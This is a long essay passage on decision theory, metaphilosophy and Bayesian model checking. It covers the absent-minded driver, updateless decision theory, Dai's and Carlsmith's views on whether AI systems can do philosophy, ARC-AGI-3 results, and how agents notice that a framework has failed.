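Philosophers argue about that question in the Sleeping Beauty problem, where a woman wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss and can't remember any earlier waking. "Thirders" adjust their probabilities as Aumann and his colleagues do, while "halfers" keep to the coin's known chance. Schwarz, a halfer, shows that if the driver forms his beliefs that way and assumes he will choose the same p at both exits, his calculation at an exit reduces to 4p − 3p², the same as in the bar.

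Halfers still have to be careful about how they bet. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a case in which an agent makes one stop if a fair coin lands heads and two if it lands tails, and can't tell the stops apart. A halfer who bets according to his probabilities will accept, at every stop, a bet that wins $1.10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. He wins $1.10 if the coin lands heads but loses $2 if it lands tails, because he bets twice, so he loses 45 cents on average. If he went back to the deeper principle, he would count the bets on each branch and refuse.

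### Updateless decision theory

In Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, the basic rule is to choose a policy. The agent always keeps its original probabilities. It chooses the policy with the best expected result under those probabilities, then does what that policy specifies for its current situation.

In a LessWrong post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Dai represents the driver's world as a short program that runs the driver's decision procedure at the first exit with a random number as input. If the output is "continue", the program runs the procedure again at the second exit with a new random number, and then calculates the payoff. The procedure finds the pattern of outputs with the highest average payoff, and so returns "exit" for a third of the possible inputs. The same approach works for copies of an agent in identical rooms, since a single procedure determines what they all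 do.

The theory also covers cases where an act planned for one observation affects what happens after a different one. In counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he pays the agent $10,000, but only if he predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. Dai's theory tells the agent to pay, because before the toss a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. An agent that conditionalizes on tails refuses, because at that point paying would only lose it $100.

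Many people find this hard to accept, since the agent has seen the coin and knows it won't get the $10,000. Someone who agrees that paying was the best plan can still ask why the agent should follow it now that it knows more. The driver's case doesn't raise this question, because he learns nothing by arriving at an exit.

Dai also admits that he doesn't find his theory very satisfying as an account of what the driver should believe, because it gives the right answer without using the probability that the driver is at the first exit. He suspects that Aumann and his colleagues preferred their more complicated method partly because this probability seems like it should matter.

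It is also unclear how much the agent knows at the start. Suppose the predictor replaces the coin with the millionth digit of pi, treating an odd digit as tails. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit thinks either result is equally likely and plans to pay. An agent that calculated it before making any plans, and found that it was odd, sees no benefit in paying. To apply the theory, someone has to decide which calculated results the agent should ignore when it plans.

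Another difficulty is that the agent must know which events depend on its decision procedure. This is obvious in Dai's program for the driver's world, because the program calls the procedure by name. An agent in the real world would have to work out which other people, copies or predictions depend on the same reasoning. It would also have to consider what would happen if its procedure returned a different answer, even though a fixed procedure can return only one answer for a given input.

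### Where deletion has to stop

An agent can derive good rules for updating by choosing the best policy from the outset, but it can't derive its prior this way. If the coin in fact alternated, the agent with two hypotheses about the coin would gain nothing from this approach, because the best policy according to its prior would still include buying all the losing tickets.

Zhao, an economist who studies how people update on unexpected information, points out that a Bayesian must have thought of every possible signal before receiving one, which is impossible when the information is a surprise. The agent could treat the moment of surprise as a new starting point, but it would then need a new prior, and the principle doesn't determine which one.

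The agent also needs a utility function. The absent-minded driver should continue with probability 2/3 because the motel is worth 1 to him. If it were worth 2 or more, he should always continue. He can't find out what the motel is worth to him by studying policies.

The driver also needs a way to come up with the policies he compares. He could put a pebble in his cup holder at the first exit and look for it at the next one. He would then get home every time, for a payoff of 4 instead of 4/3. Piccione and Rubinstein rule out such memory aids to study forgetting, which is reasonable in a thought experiment. A real driver could use the pebble, but he won't think of it by comparing the policies already on his list.

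Even a complete list could be too long to use. Ten coin flips have 1,024 possible records, so there are 2^1,024 possible policies for whether to buy a ticket after each record, a number with 309 digits. An agent that conditionalizes has to consider only the record it has seen. It therefore makes sense to use the derived rule in ordinary cases and derive it again from the deeper principles when one of its assumptions may have failed, though the agent has to suspect the failure to know when to do this.

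Finally, the agent might forget the principle of choosing the best policy. It could perhaps recover part of it from the thought that it shouldn't choose a dominated strategy, but if it lost that as well, it would need something deeper. A computer with its whole memory erased can't regenerate anything, so every agent that can regenerate its rules must start with some that it hasn't derived. Some philosophers allow a basic method to support itself, though a bad method might do that too. Yudkowsky's test can show that one person would recover more than another after the same loss, but not whether the rules they have left are correct or would be enough to produce a principle nobody has thought of yet. Dai thinks people find new principles through philosophical reasoning.

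## Philosophical reasoning as a general method for unfamiliar questions

Wei Dai became interested in philosophical reasoning by asking where each of his earlier subjects came from. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), he recalls that an interest in science led him to the philosophy of science, then to Bayesian probability and the universal prior, and then to decision theory. Decision theory seemed to come from philosophers doing philosophy, so he began to ask what they were doing, which is the subject of metaphilosophy.

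In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai suggests that philosophy is what people do with questions that confuse them or that they have no established method for answering. A chemist who wants to know a compound's melting point can heat a sample. Someone who wants to know whether the suffering of insects matters has no such procedure, but she can make some progress by comparing insects with animals she already cares about, looking for a principle that explains why she cares, and checking whether the principle has absurd results in other cases.

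Dai thinks this way of reasoning may be fully general, though his only argument is that nobody seems to have a reason to think it isn't. He is more confident that it is slow. People have worked on some philosophical problems for thousands of years without solving them, and a person could spend a lifetime on one and still have little reason to be confident in the answer. That is too slow for someone who has to decide quickly, such as a driver coming off a ferry.

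Dai therefore thinks people should mostly use philosophy to find faster methods. People have used it to develop logic, decision theory and an account of how science works, which others could then apply without doing philosophy. He hopes metaphilosophy could do the same for philosophy.

Some readers doubted that the general problem would be easier than the particular ones. One compared starting with the general problem to a person who can't do mathematics proposing to work on meta-mathematics instead. Another pointed out that adding numbers is much easier than specifying an algorithm for addition. Dai replied that people can already do philosophy, just very slowly, and that a general solution sometimes requires less understanding of each case. For example, a program with a good decision theory might solve a complicated decision problem that its programmer didn't understand. But people usually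 find general methods after solving many particular problems. Pascal and Fermat worked out how to divide the stakes of an unfinished game long before anyone wrote down the axioms of probability. In 2023 Dai said he wasn't making much progress on metaphilosophy by himself.

### An answer that might still change

Dai compares philosophy to a General Turing Machine, an idea from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. A General Turing Machine can change what it has already printed and never has to stop, whereas an ordinary program prints its answer and stops. The machine solves a problem if it changes its answer only a finite number of times and the last answer is correct.

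Such a machine can solve the halting problem, which no ordinary program can. It first writes "never stops", then runs the given program and changes its answer to "stops" if the program does. It makes at most one change, and its final answer is always right. But if the answer is still "never stops" after a million years, nobody can tell from watching whether it is final.

Dai thinks people are in the same position with philosophical questions. One reader gave the example of the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. Philosophers had accepted it for about 2,300 years and had no sign in 1962 that this was about to change. Edmund Gettier published counterexamples the next year. In a similar case, a woman looks at a stopped clock at the time it happens to show. Her belief about the time is true, and she has a good reason for it, but she doesn't know what time it is.

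A proof can end an argument in mathematics because other people can check every step, but in philosophy someone may think of a new objection to any step, and someone else may then object to that objection. Dai suspects that no fixed number of rounds of objections would settle every philosophical question.

If philosophy is exactly like a General Turing Machine, it can't be fully general. No General Turing Machine can work out, for every such machine, whether it will ever settle on an answer. If one could, someone could build a second machine that did the opposite of what the first predicted, by changing its answer whenever the current prediction was "will settle" and leaving it alone otherwise. Putnam used the same kind of argument against computable predictors. Dai says only that philosophy seems a lot like such a machine, so he could give up full generality and still claim that philosophy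 covers far more than any other method.

### Proposing, judging and learning

Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three parts: proposing ideas and arguments, evaluating them, and updating a hidden state based on what one has seen so far. Changes in this hidden state affect how people propose and evaluate ideas and arguments.

Suppose a student is thinking about the absent-minded driver problem. She proposes that the driver recalculate at each exit, then rejects this because it gives him a lower average payoff than his original plan. She is now suspicious of any argument that treats a repeated decision as if it happened once. Her suspicion changes which ideas occur to her next and how harshly she judges them, but her notes may contain only the proposal and the calculation.

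Dai uses the model to explain why it would be hard to train a machine to do philosophy. Training a system to evaluate arguments as people do, and then having a computer search for the arguments with the highest scores, would leave out how people come up with arguments and how their thinking changes over time. There are few examples of good new ideas to learn from, and the hidden state doesn't appear in the record.

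The search could also go wrong even if the evaluator were very good. Suppose the evaluator accepts one in every million bad arguments. A philosopher who writes a hundred arguments will almost certainly never have a bad one accepted, but a computer that searches ten million bad arguments will find about ten that pass, and some of them may score higher than any sound argument.

Ruthenis, in *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, tries to say more exactly what people are looking for when they propose ideas. On this account, philosophical reasoning means finding a new set of concepts that divides a subject into parts that people can study separately. The concepts should capture everything the parts have in common. If H stands for the concepts and L₁, L₂ and so on for the parts, the condition is roughly:

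P(L₁ given H and all the other parts) = P(L₁ given H)

For example, if an agent's only concept of the alternating coin is that it has an even chance of heads, each flip still gives information about the next one. Once the agent has the concept "alternates, beginning with heads", it can work out any outcome from the flip's number, and the other flips give it no further information.

A concept should also work across the whole subject. Chemists once explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston, but it had to have positive weight in some materials and negative weight in metals, which get heavier when they burn. Ruthenis contrasts searching for concepts with applying them. Predicting how a political crisis will affect the world economy may be very difficult, but it involves applying political and economic concepts that already exist.

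This makes part of Dai's model more precise, but the formula only tests a set of concepts someone has already proposed. Ruthenis thinks people find these concepts through a partly random search with some unknown shortcuts. The account also suits physics better than ethics, because it isn't clear what data a concept of moral importance would have to explain.

### Whether confusion is just a spread of probabilities

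A reader of Dai's 2019 post thought that a Bayesian with a wide prior would already behave as if it were confused, and gave the example of a coin that lands heads a thousand times and then tails.

Suppose that before the tail, the agent is about 99 percent sure that the coin always lands heads. It gives a probability of 1 percent to the coin landing tails once in a thousand flips, and 1 in 50,000 to someone having swapped in an ordinary coin. The tail rules out the coin that always lands heads. A tail is 500 times as likely from an ordinary coin as from one that rarely lands tails, but the swap was 500 times less likely to begin with, so the agent now thinks these two explanations are equally likely. Its probability for heads on the next flip has dropped from 0.99998 to about 0.75. It has good reason to stop betting and watch, since one more tail would make the swap 500 times as likely as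 the alternative.

This account explains confusion about facts well. But one of Dai's examples is whether it would be worse for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for an enormous number of people each to get a speck of dust in one eye. Someone who hears this question may be confused without having observed anything surprising. She could spread her credence across several moral theories, but she would still have to think of the theories and work out what they imply.

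Much of philosophy consists of working out implications. But an agent that obeyed the standard framework's axioms would already be certain of every logical truth, so it could never learn anything from an argument that only drew out the consequences of its beliefs. Gettier's readers, by contrast, learned something even though he gave them no new observations.

### Whether philosophers answer questions

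Another reader objected that philosophers are good at asking questions and separating out manageable parts for a science to study, but terrible at finding answers. The way people use the word "philosophy" partly explains this. Ruthenis lists physics, chemistry, economics and psychology as fields that grew out of philosophy or something close to it. Once people have a reliable method for a question, they usually stop calling it philosophical, so the questions still called philosophical are mostly the unanswered ones.

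This argument defends philosophers' record but weakens the case that their method is general. The successes all involve questions for which a reliable method was eventually found, so they provide little evidence about the remaining questions, some of which may have no such method. Physics also required experiments, so its success isn't due to philosophy alone.

A commenter on Dai's 2023 post argued that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality. He expected to learn more philosophy from building a company than from thinking alone. Dai asked which philosophical questions this would clarify. The commenter answered that acting in the world had made him less confused about everything from practical decisions to his own values.

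Feedback helps when a wrong answer has visible consequences. A shepherd's apprentice who misunderstands the pebbles will eventually leave an animal in the pasture. But a company could do well for a century even if its founder was wrong about whether insects matter.

### Whether there is a correct answer to find

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, agrees with much of Dai's account. He thinks an important part of philosophy is deciding how to extend concepts and practices to cases they weren't made for. A philosopher compares a general principle with her intuitions about particular cases and revises whichever she trusts less, until they fit. Philosophers call this result reflective equilibrium.

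Carlsmith doubts that philosophical reasoning always has a correct result. For example, two people might start with the same moral views, refine them in different ways, and end up disagreeing about using pigs in medical experiments, perhaps without either having made a mistake. People may still care a great deal that their views are extended in their own way, even if they can't explain what that way is.

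If he is right, a General Turing Machine could not solve some philosophical questions, because no final answer would count as correct. People might eventually agree, but their agreement would show only that they reason alike. This is plausible for some questions in ethics, which Carlsmith considers the clearest case. It is much less plausible for the absent-minded driver, because one way of reasoning gets him a higher average payoff than another.

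Carlsmith's practical concern is advanced AI systems, which will often have to apply human concepts in situations no human has faced. He expects them to become capable of reasoning as people would on reflection, but worries more about whether they will be disposed to do so. Suppose a system is trying not to manipulate someone, but can predict her reaction to anything it might say. It can't settle what counts as manipulation just by asking her, because her answer would depend on how it worded the question.

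He doesn't think people have to solve all of philosophy first. Many mistakes do little harm, and borderline cases often matter less because they are borderline. Someone who values life might not know whether a self-copying pattern in a computer simulation is alive, but it probably lacks much of what she values in living things.

Dai replied that Carlsmith doesn't emphasize the difficulties enough. People would have to judge the systems' philosophy, a slow and expensive process, without a trustworthy standard to check it against. Dai also argued that much of human philosophy must be wrong, since philosophers disagree so much, even within one tradition. Developers would have to impose their own tradition on everyone, reproduce all the traditions with their mistakes, or find some compromise, and he considered none of these acceptable.

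The argument from disagreement assumes that the philosophers' questions have correct answers. If there is no correct way to extend a moral concept to pigs, two people can disagree about it without either being wrong. Dai's worry about imposing one tradition doesn't need this assumption. The worry may even be stronger if the assumption is false, because the developers couldn't defend their choice by saying that their tradition was correct.

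### How machines handle new puzzles

Dai wrote in 2019 that people sometimes notice that a situation is unlike anything they know, and feel confused instead of confidently applying what they learned before. Machine-learning systems, by contrast, he wrote, extrapolate "in an essentially random way" when an input is unlike their training data.

That is no longer true of the best systems on at least one kind of new problem. The nonprofit ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games that its *Leaderboard* describes as a test of whether AI agents can adapt on the fly to new interactive environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent in September 2026, at a cost of about $26,000. The model used ARC Prize's standard harness, software that connects a model to the games and lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep.

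With a different harness, Astra scored 99.9 percent. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes this harness as proprietary software that rival developers can't use. It also reports ARC Prize's finding that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many per level on average. A system that extrapolated at random couldn't complete the levels in so few actions.

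An earlier OpenAI model also depended heavily on its harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did much better when it could retain its earlier reasoning and condense long records. With these settings, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first. These scores therefore measure a model together with its memory system. The higher score may be more useful for judging the whole system, but the standard harness is fairer for comparing models.

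The games are new to the system, but some of what it has learned to rely on still holds. As Live Science notes, they are closed and deterministic. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, so a system can try things, remember what happened and plan. It can also find out whether it has solved a level, whereas a person wondering whether insects matter can't check her answer by trying it.

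The scores also don't show whether a system would notice that a question was badly posed or that its concepts no longer applied, which was half of Dai's contrast. Evidence about machine philosophy is much weaker. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog rates current models' answers to philosophical questions above those of most undergraduates but below those of PhD students. This is one writer's impression, and Dai warns that a system could look competent at philosophy while missing important parts of it.

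### Judging philosophy by success elsewhere

*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) summarizes the philosopher's view that philosophy is a science like mathematics, and that its methods differ from those of other sciences no more than those sciences' methods differ from one another. The post concludes that if Williamson is right, an AI that can do all the other sciences should also be able to do philosophy, but it considers Dai more likely to be right.

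A reader asked why, if philosophical reasoning is a general method for unfamiliar questions, philosophy has nothing comparable to Solomonoff induction in science or formal logic in mathematics. This objection isn't decisive, because mathematicians proved theorems for more than two thousand years before anyone had a complete formal logic. But those mathematicians usually agreed about which proofs worked, and philosophers agree much less often about arguments.

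Bentham's Bulldog describes two ways to get better philosophy from machines without a formal theory of it. People can often recognise better philosophy than they can produce, so one way is for human philosophers to grade AI systems on their reasoning and use the grades to improve them. The improved systems would then grade the next generation, and so on. But errors can build up. If each generation had a 95 percent chance of selecting for the right thing, the chance of ten generations in a row doing so would be only about 60 percent. In a podcast from the research organisation Forethought, Fin Moorhouse also doubted that this kind of repeated self-evaluation would work well enough.

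The other proposal, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is for developers to build several very capable systems that reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. They would test the systems on mathematics, science and forecasting, where people can check the answers, and then ask the best performers philosophical questions. This would expose systems that reasoned badly in general. But Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that getting ethics right may depend on having the right intuitions. If two systems did equally well on every test but disagreed about whether insects matter, the test results would give no reason to trust one over the other.

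## Whether an agent can tell that its framework has failed

Someone has to notice that a rule has stopped working before anyone can repair it. A driver who hasn't realised she is on the wrong side of the road won't look up the local law, try another rule of thumb or go back to first principles. The positions differ on how an agent could notice, and conditionalization alone doesn't help it do so.

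Rescaling the probabilities of the surviving hypotheses hides how badly they fit the evidence. Even if every hypothesis on the agent's list fits terribly, the agent still divides all its confidence among the least bad ones. The updating rule never adds a hypothesis or lowers the agent's confidence in the list as a whole.

A theorem by the mathematician Joseph Doob implies that, under some technical conditions, a Bayesian agent will settle on the truth if the truth is on its list of hypotheses. In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, the statisticians Gelman and Shalizi (2010) point out that because the agent is certain the truth is on its list, it is also certain that it will find it. If the truth is not on the list, the agent moves towards whichever listed hypotheses come closest to it. If two are equally close, the agent can swing between them for ever.

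The agent that watches the alternating coin and considers only a 0.6 or a 0.4 chance of heads is in this position. It can't detect the problem from the low probability of the record alone, because every particular series of 100 flips is extremely improbable. It gave this exact series a probability of about 1 in 10^31, but a series with 60 heads, which is typical of a coin with a 0.6 chance of heads, would have had a probability only about 30 times as high. To see what is wrong, the agent has to look at some specific feature of the record.

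### Counting runs

One such feature is the number of runs, or unbroken stretches of the same result. Heads, heads, tails has two runs. If the flips are independent and the chance of heads is fixed, every order of 50 heads and 50 tails is equally likely, whatever that chance is. The average number of runs is then:

1 + (2 × 50 × 50) / 100 = 51

The number of runs has a standard deviation of about 5, and the alternating coin produced 100 runs. Only two of the roughly 10^29 possible orders have that many. The agent can count runs without having thought of strict alternation, and the count is evidence against both of its hypotheses and every other fixed chance of heads.

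Gelman and Shalizi recommend a general test for model failure, the posterior predictive check. An analyst fits a model to the data, simulates many new data sets from the fitted model, and compares them with the real one. If the simulations rarely resemble the real data in some important respect, the model is wrong in that respect.

The result depends on what the agent compares. Suppose it counts heads after 1,000 alternating flips. It still thinks its two hypotheses are equally likely, so about half of its simulated records have around 600 heads and the rest have around 400. The real record has 500, which matches the simulated average. If the agent checks only how often a simulation has more heads than the real record, it gets about half the time and sees nothing wrong. A graph of the simulated counts would show that almost none are close to 500. Gelman and Shalizi generally prefer graphs,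 and they mention that researchers modeling social networks had the same problem when their simulated networks fell into two groups, neither of which looked like the real network, although the average matched.

The graph could still lead the agent to make the wrong repair. If the agent added a fair coin to its list, it would explain the 500 heads but miss the alternation. Counting runs can also miss a pattern. A coin that repeats heads, heads, tails, tails produces 50 runs in 100 flips, which is close to the average for independent flips.

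### Whether checking is a kind of updating

Gelman and Shalizi think that checks like these are essential to good Bayesian statistics but aren't themselves Bayesian updating. One of their examples is a study of income and voting in the United States. Their first model assumed that income had the same effect on voting in every state. They plotted the survey answers against the model and saw that the model didn't fit. When they let the effect vary by state, they found that the gap between how rich and poor people voted was much larger in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true.

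In another study, Gelman and a colleague started with the usual assumption that redrawing electoral districts shifts the advantage between the parties by a constant amount. A graph showed that redistricting mainly shrank the advantage, whichever party had it. Bayes' theorem can only compare hypotheses that somebody has already stated, but in both studies the researchers saw the first model fail before they had a rival to compare it with. Gelman and Shalizi say the same happened in physics around 1900. Physicists knew of several results that Newton's theory couldn't explain, including Mercury's orbit, so they could tell something was wrong before anyone had thought of relativity or quantum mechanics.

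Bayesians usually reply that anyone willing to consider models outside her list should enlarge the list and update on that, an argument Gelman and Shalizi quote from the statistician Mark Schervish. The psychologist Kruschke (2013) makes a similar argument in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*. He agrees that checks are important, because updating shows only which of the available options are less bad. But he thinks a check should lead to Bayesian estimation of a wider model, which he says avoids relying on a "non-Bayesian deus ex machina" (Kruschke 2012).

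This works well for the alternating coin. Suppose the agent adds a model in which each flip has some fixed chance of differing from the one before, and treats every value of that chance as equally likely. Under the new model, 100 alternating flips have a probability of 1/2 × 1/100, or 0.005, compared with about 1 in 10^31 under the old hypotheses. Even an agent that gave the new model a starting credence of one in a billion would now be practically certain of it. The agent would give heads on flip 101 a probability of 100/101, or about 0.99.

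Kruschke is right that a wider model is more useful to the agent than a count of runs, because the agent can use the model to make predictions. Checks also give false alarms, and running many checks makes a false alarm more likely, as trying ten analyses did for the researchers testing hypotheses. When the data set is large enough, some check will reject almost any model, since nearly all models are approximations. Gelman and Shalizi therefore use checks to learn how a model fails and whether the failure affects the conclusions they care about.

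But the agent had no reason to write down the wider model until somebody looked at how one flip followed another. Even if the agent had included that model from the start, it could still have missed other patterns. On a coin that repeats heads, heads, tails, tails, a flip differs from the one before about half the time, so the wider model would also settle on a probability of about 0.5 and fail to capture the pattern. Gelman and Shalizi report that however many models they think of, there are always others that hadn't occurred to them. Kruschke's method is a good way to complete a repair once something else has prompted it.

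### What to believe after thinking of something new

Once an agent thinks of a new possibility, it has to decide how much credence to give it and where that credence should come from. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2010) note that a Bayesian's set of possibilities can only shrink as evidence comes in, whereas people often discover possibilities they had never considered. For example, French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, not knowing that mosquitoes carried yellow fever and were breeding in the bowls.

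Karni and Vierø's rule preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities, as does the repair for the physics student who hears of a new theory. Suppose an agent thinks A is three times as likely as B, then thinks of C and gives it a probability of 0.2. A and B share the remaining 0.8, so A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.2.

| Hypothesis | Before thinking of C | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.6 |
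| B | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| C | not considered | 0.2 |

If the agent later ruled out C, conditionalization would return its probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25, which is why Karni and Vierø call the rule reverse Bayesianism. The rule does not determine the 0.2.

With the coin, a lot depends on the credence the agent gives a new theory and on when that credence applies. Suppose the agent first thinks of strict alternation after flip 100 and gives it a credence of 0.001 at that point. It will need about ten more alternating flips before it considers alternation more likely than not. If it instead decides that alternation deserved a credence of 0.001 before the first flip, and then counts all 100 flips as evidence, it will be practically certain at once. The second approach seems better, but it is easy to abuse unless theories contrived to fit the data start with a tiny credence. Rathmanner and Hutter take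 this approach and do give such theories a tiny starting credence.

### Counterexamples to keeping the ratios

Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) that rational people don't always keep the old ratios between probabilities when they become aware of a new possibility. In one of their examples, a man's partner has told him that she is working late, but he sees her go into his best friend's house. He becomes convinced that the two are lovers and not just good friends. Then someone suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for his birthday. He had already considered both an affair and a friendship, but an affair now seems less likely relative to a friendship. This change doesn't seem irrational.

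The same can happen when someone splits up possibilities she already had. Suppose a woman thinks tonight's foreign film is equally likely to be a thriller or a comedy. It then occurs to her that the language might be easy or difficult. She thinks the cinema's owner prefers simple films, so she gives easy language a probability of 0.8. If she thinks the chance of a thriller is 0.7 when the language is easy and 0.3 when it is difficult, her probability for a thriller becomes:

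0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

A defender of the rule could say that the woman first becomes aware of the new distinction and keeps her ratios, and then learns something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson think this second step is artificial, because she has learned nothing new about the film. The step is more plausible when becoming aware is itself informative. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) covers that case by combining the new possibilities with ordinary conditionalization. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) also extend the original rule to discoveries that rule out some of the old possibilities.

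The philosopher Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, has a pair of examples that cause more trouble. In the first, a guest is staying in a flat that Bob rents a room in and shares with his landlord. She hears someone singing in the shower and thinks it is equally likely to be either of them. Then it occurs to her that there might be another tenant. In the second, she is about to see a fair coin tossed and believes that the tails side always shows a lion. Then she finds out that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. If she gives each new possibility 0.2, her credences should change roughly like this:

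| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The landlord is singing | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Bob is singing | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Another tenant is singing | not considered | 0.2 |
| Heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tails, with a lion | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Tails, with Stonehenge | not considered | 0.2 |

In the flat example, the credence given to the new possibility comes equally from both old ones, while in the coin example it comes only from the lion. The guest's initial credences had the same structure in both cases, so no rule based only on those credences can give both answers.

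Mahtani thinks the guest already had some attitude to the possibility of another tenant, even though she hadn't consciously considered it. She would be only mildly surprised to meet one if she were visiting for the first time and the place looked like shared housing, but astonished if she were a close friend who had often stayed there. Norton could explain the coin more simply by saying that a coin's engraving doesn't affect how it lands. Either way, the right change depends on what the guest knows about flats and coins.

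In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds to Mahtani by having the agent first revise its set of possibilities and only then extend its credences to the new set. This may save a version of Karni and Vierø's rule, though the agent still has to know enough about its subject to revise the possibilities correctly. According to the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, epistemologists don't yet have a satisfactory account of how credences should change when awareness grows.

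### Reserving probability for "something else"

An agent that expects to have missed something could set aside some probability for "something else", which philosophers call a catch-all hypothesis. It might start with 0.6 for hypothesis A, 0.2 for hypothesis B and 0.2 for the catch-all. When it thinks of hypothesis C, it can take C's probability from the catch-all and leave A and B unchanged. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) reports that Karni and Vierø later extended their theory to agents who have beliefs about becoming aware of new things.

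The hypothesis "something else" makes no definite prediction. To update after the coin lands heads, the agent needs the probability of heads if that hypothesis is true. That probability is 1 if the coin always lands heads and 0 if it always lands tails, and the agent can't average over possibilities it hasn't thought of.

The agent could stipulate that the catch-all gives heads a probability of 0.5 on every flip. Suppose it gives the catch-all a credence of 0.1 and divides the rest equally between its two hypotheses about the coin. After 100 alternating flips, its credence in the catch-all has risen to about 0.46. This rise does not reveal the alternating pattern, because any record of 100 flips with 50 heads would have produced it, including an ordinary one from a fair coin. The agent would also still give heads a probability of 0.5 on the next flip.

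The stipulation lowers the combined probability of the two listed hypotheses from 0.9 to 0.54. More generally, Gelman and Shalizi argue that adding a catch-all can substantially change the probabilities of all the other hypotheses. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can always make sense of the catch-all, because knowing what "none of the above" covers seems to require some grasp of the full range of possibilities, including those the agent can't describe.

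De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends the catch-all and thinks orthodox Bayesianism handles new possibilities well. On this view, becoming aware of something means becoming able to tell apart possibilities that one had lumped together. An agent that thinks of alternation has divided "something else" into "the coin alternates" and "something else again". This describes the change naturally, but the agent still can't make the division until it has thought of alternation. A catch-all is more useful as a reason for caution. An agent that gives the catch-all a probability of 0.2 has good reason to refuse a bet that would ruin the agent if all its listed hypotheses were wrong.

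### How the positions could be tested

Universalists can say that an agent with the exact universal prior wouldn't need a separate check to detect computable patterns. Since nobody can run the exact method, they have to treat checks as a way of finding a better approximation that takes little computation. Researchers could compare narrow models that people check and repair with much broader models that only update, giving both the same data and computing time. If the checked models consistently did better, that would be evidence against relying on a broad prior in practice. But checks would be much less important than Gelman and Shalizi think if the broad models caught failures just as early. Their examples show that checks worked in their own research, but not how well a broader model would have done.

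Norton's theory implies that scientists notice a failure when a fact they relied on conflicts with other evidence. Failures should therefore go unnoticed for longer in a new field, where there is little other evidence. If researchers with almost no background knowledge noticed failures as quickly as physicists or chemists do, Norton would have trouble explaining how.

Yudkowsky's idea of regeneration helps here because someone who knows why a rule works can tell when it is likely to fail. A check of the driver's record over her 990 days in France would find no problem, but if she knows that her habit depends on French law, she can tell that it may fail in another country. An experimenter could test this benefit by teaching a rule to two groups, explaining the reasons to only one of them, and then breaking one of the rule's assumptions. If the group that knew the reasons noticed no sooner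 than the other, Yudkowsky would be wrong about this benefit.

Researchers who study heuristics need a warning sign that is simple and works in many environments, and the obvious one is a drop in accuracy. It seems to have been enough for the people in the creditworthiness experiment, but those who trusted coloured cues were slow to change. If most people are that slow even with clear feedback, saying that each heuristic is rational in the right environment isn't much use. Schurz's meta-inductivist gets no warning from comparing its methods if they all miss the same pattern.

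Chapman thinks people learn from experience to notice when a method doesn't fit, and Dai thinks people sometimes feel confused when a situation is unlike anything they know. Researchers could test both claims by giving experienced analysts and beginners a set of problems, some of which break the assumptions of the standard method, and counting the failures they notice and their false alarms. If the analysts did no better than beginners with a checklist, Chapman's case for a special skill would be much weaker. Dai's claim would be doubtful if people felt no more confused by the problems that break the assumptions than by the ordinary ones. Gettier's case already suggests that confusion is an unreliable signal, since philosophers had no sign that their theory of knowledge was about to fail.

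## Whether rules can govern their own revision

When an agent notices that a rule has failed, it has to choose another. If it chooses well, it may be following a further rule for choosing rules, which someone could write down and add to the account of reasoning. But the agent would then have to judge when and how to apply that further rule. Chapman raised this difficulty for meta-rationality, and it also arises for anyone who uses heuristics to choose other heuristics. Philosophers have long known about it, but they disagree about what it proves.

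### The tortoise and Achilles

Lewis Carroll (1895), in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, starts from a simple argument in Euclid:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to force him to accept it. Achilles asks him to grant (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C, has Achilles write it down, and still doesn't accept Z. He says he would first have to grant (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. In the last scene, some months later, Achilles has written down a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more. Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in an introduction to the dialogue, report that nobody replied to it in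 Carroll's lifetime, though it is now a classic of the philosophy of logic.

Achilles keeps adding premises, but however many he adds, the Tortoise still has to infer the conclusion from them.

Immanuel Kant had noticed a similar problem with judgement in his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). A medical rule may specify the treatment for a disease, but a doctor still has to recognise that her patient has it. If she used a second rule for recognising cases, she would have to apply that one correctly too. Kant concluded that judgement is a talent that people can practise but can't acquire from rules. He added that a doctor or judge may know many excellent rules and still misapply them.

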